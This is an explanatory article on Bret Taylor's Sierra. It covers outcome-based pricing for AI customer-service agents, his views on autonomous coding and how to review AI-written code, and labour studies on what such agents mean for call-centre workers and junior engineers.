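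The definition can also change. Since March 12, 2026, Intercom has charged for some conversations that end with a human, if the client designed the procedure that way. This is reasonable when the agent has saved the staff some work, for example by collecting the details of a disputed payment, but it weakens the simple promise that an escalation is free.

Zendesk, another customer service company, waits 72 hours and charges only for resolutions that a language model confirms, Rike and Buchanan reported. That is stricter than treating a customer's silence as a resolution, though the model may fail to detect that a polite answer was wrong. A better contract would cancel the fee if the customer raised the same problem again through any channel within, say, a month. Sierra is well placed to offer this because it can run one agent across a company's phone line and chat.

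Bain & Company suggests telling an output from an outcome by asking who bears the risk of poor quality. By that test, a resolution is only partly an outcome, because the client usually pays for mistakes like the one Air Canada's chatbot made.

### When a result costs more than its price

Intercom priced Fin at $0.99 per resolution although it expected each one to cost $1.21, so it planned to lose 22 cents each time. Chief executive Eoghan McCabe later said Fin had reached the gross margins of ordinary software. Intercom hasn't published the figures, but Fin could have reached those margins at the same price if the cost of each resolution fell far enough.

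Intercom also has to pay for the conversations Fin doesn't resolve. Fin's resolution rate was about 35% at launch and later rose to about 65%. If the $1.21 was based on the launch rate, each conversation cost about 42 cents. At a 65% rate, that would come to about 65 cents per resolution, leaving a margin of roughly a third. To reach the 80% margin typical of subscription software, Intercom would also have had to cut the cost of each conversation by about 70%. It did make some large savings, for example by moving a summarization task that cost $250,000 a month to a cheaper model of its own.

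Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, attributed only a couple of percentage points of the rise in Fin's resolution rate to better underlying models. That supports Taylor's claim that outcome pricing rewards a vendor for improving its product. It also means a vendor needs enough money to last until the improvements arrive. Rike and Buchanan found no published gross margin for Sierra, so outsiders can't tell how close Sierra is to that point.

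Competition may push prices down before costs fall. McCabe put the full cost of a human resolution at $26, which makes $0.99 look cheap. But Taylor conceded to the founders that agents would be compared with other agents "ten years from now", and he called cost savings "a temporary drug". The comparison has already begun. In April 2026 HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer service software, replaced its charge of $1 per conversation with 50 cents per resolved conversation. If an agent resolves 70% of its cases, revenue per conversation falls from $1 to 35 cents.

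This matters for the trillion-dollar forecast. Taylor told Cheeky Pint that AI could cut the cost of a phone call from $10 or $20 to 10 or 20 cents. Cheaper service does increase demand, and he said one retailer's customers had two or three times as many conversations after it introduced an agent, but that increase is far too small to offset a hundredfold fall in price. Sierra doesn't need to capture all current spending on call centres, but that spending is a poor guide to what agents will eventually earn.

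### Who earns the credit for a sale?

Taylor's answer is to help companies grow. He said a measurable increase in a client's revenue is always worth more than a cost saving. But it is harder to prove that the agent caused the increase.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 subscribers ask to cancel. Seventy would have stayed without the agent, and 80 stay after talking to it. The agent has saved ten subscriptions, but a contract that pays for every customer who stays would count 80. If the agent offered everyone a discount, the company also gave one to the 70 people who would have stayed anyway. To test the agent fairly, the company would send a random group through the old process and pay the vendor only for the difference in how many customers stay. That takes time, and the company has to accept losing some customers in the comparison group.

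Fin avoids part of this problem by charging $10 for each lead that meets the client's own definition of "qualified". O'Reilly says in *Building outcome-based pricing for Fin for Sales* that Fin doesn't take a share of the eventual sale because it controls only the first stage. Sierra does take sales commissions. When Collison asked about a person who browses houses and doesn't buy one, Taylor admitted that there is "not a great way" to price every type of agent by outcome yet. He said Sierra could always fall back on usage pricing.

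### How widely has the model spread?

Surveys suggest outcome pricing is growing from a small base. In 2026, the investment firm ICONIQ found that 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier, according to Rike and Buchanan.

Outcome pricing is much less common in public price lists. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, examined 52 products from the Forbes list of 50 leading AI companies. Only Sierra's publicly stated that it used outcome pricing, and it gave no rates. The most common model, used by 16 of the 29 products with public pricing, was a subscription with a usage limit. Gupta found no outcome pricing outside customer service. The two results can both be right, because a company may use outcome pricing for a few clients without advertising it.

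Salesforce first charged for each conversation with its Agentforce agents, then added credits for each action, and now charges only for successful resolutions by its Help Agent, according to Morgan in *Is Bret Taylor’s Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?*. Its deputy finance chief called the mix of prices and contracts "anxiety-filled".

Other companies are moving towards charging for usage, which Poyar saw as the wider trend in October 2026, although he also expects outcome pricing to grow. Gumloop, which makes automation software, now passes on its computing costs and adds an 8% fee. HubSpot converts its different prices into credits so that customers can buy a fixed amount in advance, partly because of budgets. Taylor told the founders a story, which he wasn't sure was true, about LinkedIn switching its recruiting product to subscriptions because personnel departments couldn't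 easily approve a variable bill.

Scott Woody, who runs Metronome, a company that helps others bill for usage, thinks outcome pricing is mostly a myth. He argues that only companies with something like monopoly power or very large contracts can measure outcomes well enough to charge for them. His business gives him an interest in the answer, and Metronome sponsored Poyar's newsletter. But Sierra fits his exception quite well. Taylor says about a third of its clients have revenues above $10 billion, and a contract with a client that large can justify weeks of negotiation over what counts as a success. A vendor with thousands of small customers has to write one definition for all of them, as Fin does.

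## What does he expect to happen to software engineers and customer service workers?

Software that clients pay for by the completed job does work they used to pay people to do. Taylor has been most specific about what this means for his own trade, programming. He set out his view in *Building in the Era of Autonomous Software Development* (2024), an essay on his website, Backchannel. It begins in the back seat of a Waymo, a driverless taxi whose steering wheel turns with nobody holding it.

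Taylor said programmers in 2024 were in the "Autopilot Era". Tools such as Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, completed code for them, but the programmers stayed in control. He expected an "Autonomous Era" next, in which AI would write most of the code and the engineer would become "the operator of a code generating machine".

### Who checks the code?

Once code takes little effort to write, checking it becomes the slow part. Taylor told the Latent Space podcast in early 2025 that if engineers have to read every line, their reading speed limits how much the machines can produce. But he called it "totally unsafe" to use code that nobody has properly reviewed.

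Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI has since described a case that shows how tight this limit is. Three people used Codex, the company's coding agent, to produce about a million lines of code in five months, writing none of it by hand. That is roughly 3,000 lines per person per working day. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing one person's daily output would take a full working day. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, also says the bottleneck has moved to testing.

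In his essay, Taylor asks what might replace that reading. To see how each of his ideas would catch a mistake, suppose a coding agent writes the return-window check for the shoe shop described earlier, which allows new customers 30 days and returning customers 45.

Taylor asks first about programming languages. Python, which coding agents often use, was designed to be easy for people to write. He prefers Rust, which is harder to write but catches more errors before the program runs. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler (the tool that turns code into a working program) rejects certain memory errors that often cause security holes, so nobody has to look for them. Rust could also help the shoe shop. A Python program that searches for a customer's earlier purchase may crash when a new customer writes in, if its author overlooked that the search could find nothing. Rust makes the author state what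 should happen in that case. But its compiler wouldn't catch a window wrongly set to 54 days instead of 45.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input, such as that no refund goes out after day 45. If the code miscounts the days around 29 February, the proof fails, even if nobody thought to test that date. Engineers mostly reserve the method for security protocols and some embedded systems because it is slow and tedious. Taylor argues that tedium stops mattering when AI does the work, and he would like even the silliest phone app to have such a proof. But the rule itself can be wrong. If nobody told the engineer about the shop's unwritten 45-day exception, the AI could prove that the program refuses everyone after day 30, and the program would still be wrong.

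Tests have the same weakness. A test runs the program on one example, such as a returning customer on day 44, and compares the result with the right answer. Somebody has to know the right answer, and the AI builders in Sierra's τ^τ-Bench study sometimes didn't know it.

Taylor's last idea is a new workspace called "Mission Control". Today's editors are built around files of code, which makes little sense for someone who didn't write the code. His workspace would show demos, mock-ups and the tests the operator cares about. The shop's manager could see a loyal customer refused on day 38 and spot the error without reading code. In early 2026 he said he hadn't "quite visualized it yet".

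The workspace may be the most important of these ideas, because it shows the result to someone who knows what the shop wants. The others check the code against a rule someone has already written down. One of the Latent Space hosts raised this difficulty, and Taylor agreed with him. He said English was too imprecise for mission-critical software, and compared that imprecision to the holes in legal contracts.

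### What engineers make instead

In early 2025, Taylor wouldn't let an agent write most of his code without inspecting it. A year later, he told Cheeky Pint that coding agents had transformed in four months, and he predicted that most Silicon Valley companies would stop writing code by hand during 2026. That November, Sierra described the change in its funding announcement as having already happened.

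Checking of AI-written code has not kept up. In January 2026 Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers, who estimated that AI had written or helped to write 42% of the code they added to their projects. While 96% said they didn't fully trust such code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before adding it. Sonar has a commercial interest in these concerns, and developers' estimates of their own habits are rough. Still, the results fit the danger that Taylor's essay warned about, more software with less oversight.

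Taylor is trying to stop caring about code, and finds it hard. He told Cheeky Pint, "I don't care about the assembly language produced by the compiler", and asked why he should feel differently about the code an agent produces. One good reason is that an agent has to guess whatever its instructions leave out, while a compiler translates exact instructions by fixed rules, and decades of use have exposed most of its errors. An engineer who stops reading the code is trusting the agent's guesses, unless she has another way to check them.

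That other way is the harness, meaning the instructions, tools, tests and checks around a model. *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026) divides it into guides, which steer the agent, and sensors, which check its work. Either can be ordinary code or a model's judgement, much like Sierra's guardrails. Taylor suspects that each coding session should also produce documentation that records the customer's problem and the purpose of the change. He thinks this documentation may outlast the code. Someone replied to him online that it would be a great irony if AI left engineers with only documentation to write, since they notoriously hate writing it.

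The documentation matters because Taylor blames most bad output on missing context. He said on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025 that when a good model makes a poor decision, it almost always lacked some information. *Bret Taylor on Sierra*, a summary of the episode, describes the remedy as a loop in which the engineer collects bad outputs, works out what the model would have needed to know, and supplies it. If an agent keeps forgetting the shoe shop's exception, adding it to the project's documentation should prevent later mistakes as well, whereas correcting one file fixes only the mistake in that file.

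In 2025 Taylor recommended supplying this context through MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. By 2026 he had grown sceptical of MCP and thought a directory of plain text files often worked better, because agents can already search one.

His diagnosis that errors come from missing information is useful, but he probably overstates it. Almost any error can look that way afterwards, and in Sierra's banking tests the best model failed most tasks even when it had exactly the right documents.

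Taylor expects the engineers who gain most to be "hyper-generalists", his term for people who have good taste in design, know enough about infrastructure to build and debug a system, and understand the customer very well. He says that large companies tend to sideline such people because they aren't the best at any one speciality, but that coding agents now supply the specialist skills they lack. Collison said he had seen the same thing at Stripe. Neither man offered figures, and the forecast favors people like Taylor, who has always considered himself a generalist.

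### Ghostwriter as a test case

Sierra has applied the idea to its own product with Ghostwriter, which it launched in March 2026. Ghostwriter takes a company's written procedures, call recordings and even photos of whiteboard sketches. According to Sierra's *Agents as a Service*, it identifies the main behaviours and unusual cases, builds an agent, and tests changes in a sandbox, a closed copy where mistakes can't reach customers. A companion tool, Explorer, searches real conversations for problems, and Ghostwriter then prepares improvements for a person to review. Taylor (2026) compared this to the way software engineers now "orchestrate and review the work".

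The results come from Sierra and contain few numbers. The company says Ghostwriter can build agents for voice, chat and email in more than 30 languages, and that clients' agents can go live in weeks. Taylor said several companies had already used Ghostwriter, according to FutureParty. Sierra hasn't published how many mistakes Ghostwriter makes or how many of them reviewers catch.

Ghostwriter also fits poorly with what Taylor said about English. A client can describe an agent in ordinary sentences, and that agent may then give refunds or discuss insurance claims. Sierra can still put the strictest rules into code, but Ghostwriter has to infer those rules from the description, and a reviewer who doesn't know the business may approve an incorrect rule.

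### What happens to the people who answer the phones?

At Sierra's launch, Taylor acknowledged in Semafor's *The company using AI to change customer service* (2024) that when AI answers 70% of conversations, a person somewhere is probably getting less work. "It will be disruptive," he said, and "the transition could be awkward". He also pointed out that call-centre work is hard, with some people handling eight chats at once, and that the average worker stays for well under two years.

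That turnover makes job losses less visible. When staff leave so quickly, a company can shrink its call centre by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. The people it would have hired lose out, but layoff counts don't include them.

Taylor hopes some workers will move into better jobs. At one of Sierra's first customers, the staff who checked the agent's conversations began calling themselves "AI architects" and took charge of changing its behaviour. He compares them to Salesforce administrators, who set up that company's software without writing much code. He says nearly all of those administrators came to the work in mid-career, including some former manicurists.

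Some clerks can become AI architects, but not many. Guardian Life is handing a million calls a year to Sierra's agents, which is the work of about 167 clerks if each can handle 500 calls a month. Guardian won't need that many AI architects, because it would then save nothing on staff.

AI agents can take over the work on both ends of a phone call. Taylor said on Cheeky Pint that some health insurers use Sierra's agents to answer the phone, and some hospitals and billing companies use them to make calls. The agents have already ended up talking to each other, in English, over the ordinary telephone network.

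His advice on education is mostly for future engineers. He expects people to remember hand-written code as they now remember NASA's human calculators, but he still recommends a computer science degree. He said on Lenny's Podcast that studying computer science is "a different answer than learning to code", because it teaches systems thinking, which engineers will need to constrain a machine whose code they may not fully understand. According to Farnam Street's summary of another interview, he warned that people who define their value by today's tools risk becoming obsolete. This advice is sensible, but it offers little to call-centre workers who need a new job soon.

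### A process, not a person

Taylor rejects the idea that AI replaces people one for one. He told Cheeky Pint that "the atomic unit of productivity in AI is a process, not a person". His example is a company that takes 17 days to approve a new supplier. The legal department writes the contract, procurement negotiates, and IT adds the supplier to the company's systems. Giving each department an AI assistant saves some time on each step but leaves the waiting between steps. Taylor would put one person in charge of the whole process and ask her to cut it to 17 hours.

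He adds that this is easier than building an AI lawyer. A general tool for editing contracts has to work on every contract, but a company may offer most of its suppliers the same terms. AI could handle those contracts and send the exceptions to the legal department.

This describes a lawyer's job well, since approving suppliers is only a small part of it, but it describes call-centre work less well. If someone spends all day confirming dental benefits and an agent takes over that process, very little of the job is left. Taylor's distinction is therefore least reassuring for the workers his own product affects most.

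He also argues that companies won't simply keep the savings. If every bank or phone company can buy the same agents, competition will force each to cut prices or spend the money on winning customers. Only a monopoly could pass all the savings to shareholders. At the retailer whose customers began talking to it more, the extra conversations used up most of the savings, but the chief executive was delighted.

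Taylor also uses the example of the cash machine, which did not reduce the number of bank branches because banks gave their staff other work. He has conceded that the week a machine arrived was probably disruptive. But the number of US bank tellers fell sharply once customers moved to banking on their phones.

Reinvestment can create jobs without helping the people who lost theirs. Marc Benioff, who once ran Salesforce with Taylor, said in 2025 that AI had let him cut the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. At the time, Salesforce was hiring people to sell its AI products. It moved some support workers into other roles, but a support worker in one country can't easily become a software salesperson in another. And when companies use the savings to lower prices, the new jobs may appear in different industries.

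### What the labour studies found

The best-known study of AI in customer service is encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies, and the workers decided whether to use them. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30% for the least skilled and newest workers, while the most experienced gained little, probably because the assistant had learned from their conversations.

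But those workers stayed in every conversation and used an early assistant, from 2020 and 2021. Sierra's agents finish the easier cases alone and pass the hard ones to people. Taylor says this made the human staff at one client much happier. Newcomers may have a different experience, since they usually learn on the easy cases.

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen then studied employment in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, a large US payroll company. In the November 2025 version, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

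Critics point out that the decline began around late 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared, interest rates were rising and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The economists allowed for changes that affected a whole firm, and the pattern remained when they left out technology companies. This answers much but not all of the objection, because firms may cut junior staff first in any downturn. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations, though their records stop before agents could do much work alone.

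The payment company Klarna shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from a single case. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time support workers. It stopped most hiring and let its workforce shrink as people left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again. The recruitment started small, and later that year Klarna said its assistant was doing the work of 853 people, though many had taken the return to hiring as proof that the replacement had failed. Klarna also relied on outsourcing firms for much of its support, so many of the affected jobs were never held by its own employees.

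Opinion on software engineers is just as divided. Shortly before Collison interviewed Taylor, the payments company Block announced that it would cut nearly half its staff and linked the cuts to AI. In June 2026, Willison drew attention to an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't, even though software engineering is unusually well suited to AI. Newton (2026) reports in *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job* that Clara Shih, a former Meta executive, expects AI to displace the most junior jobs.

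These views are compatible if companies keep their experienced engineers and hire fewer beginners. A study of Python code on GitHub, published in *Science* in January 2026, is consistent with this. It found that less experienced programmers used AI more, but only experienced ones produced measurably more code with it. The result for support workers was the reverse, perhaps because a beginner can recognise a helpful reply to a customer more easily than a flaw in a program.

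People learn to judge software by writing a lot of it badly, and many learn what customers want by answering their complaints. If companies give both kinds of beginner's work to agents, they will need another way to train Taylor's hyper-generalists, who are supposed to direct those agents, and he hasn't said what it would be.
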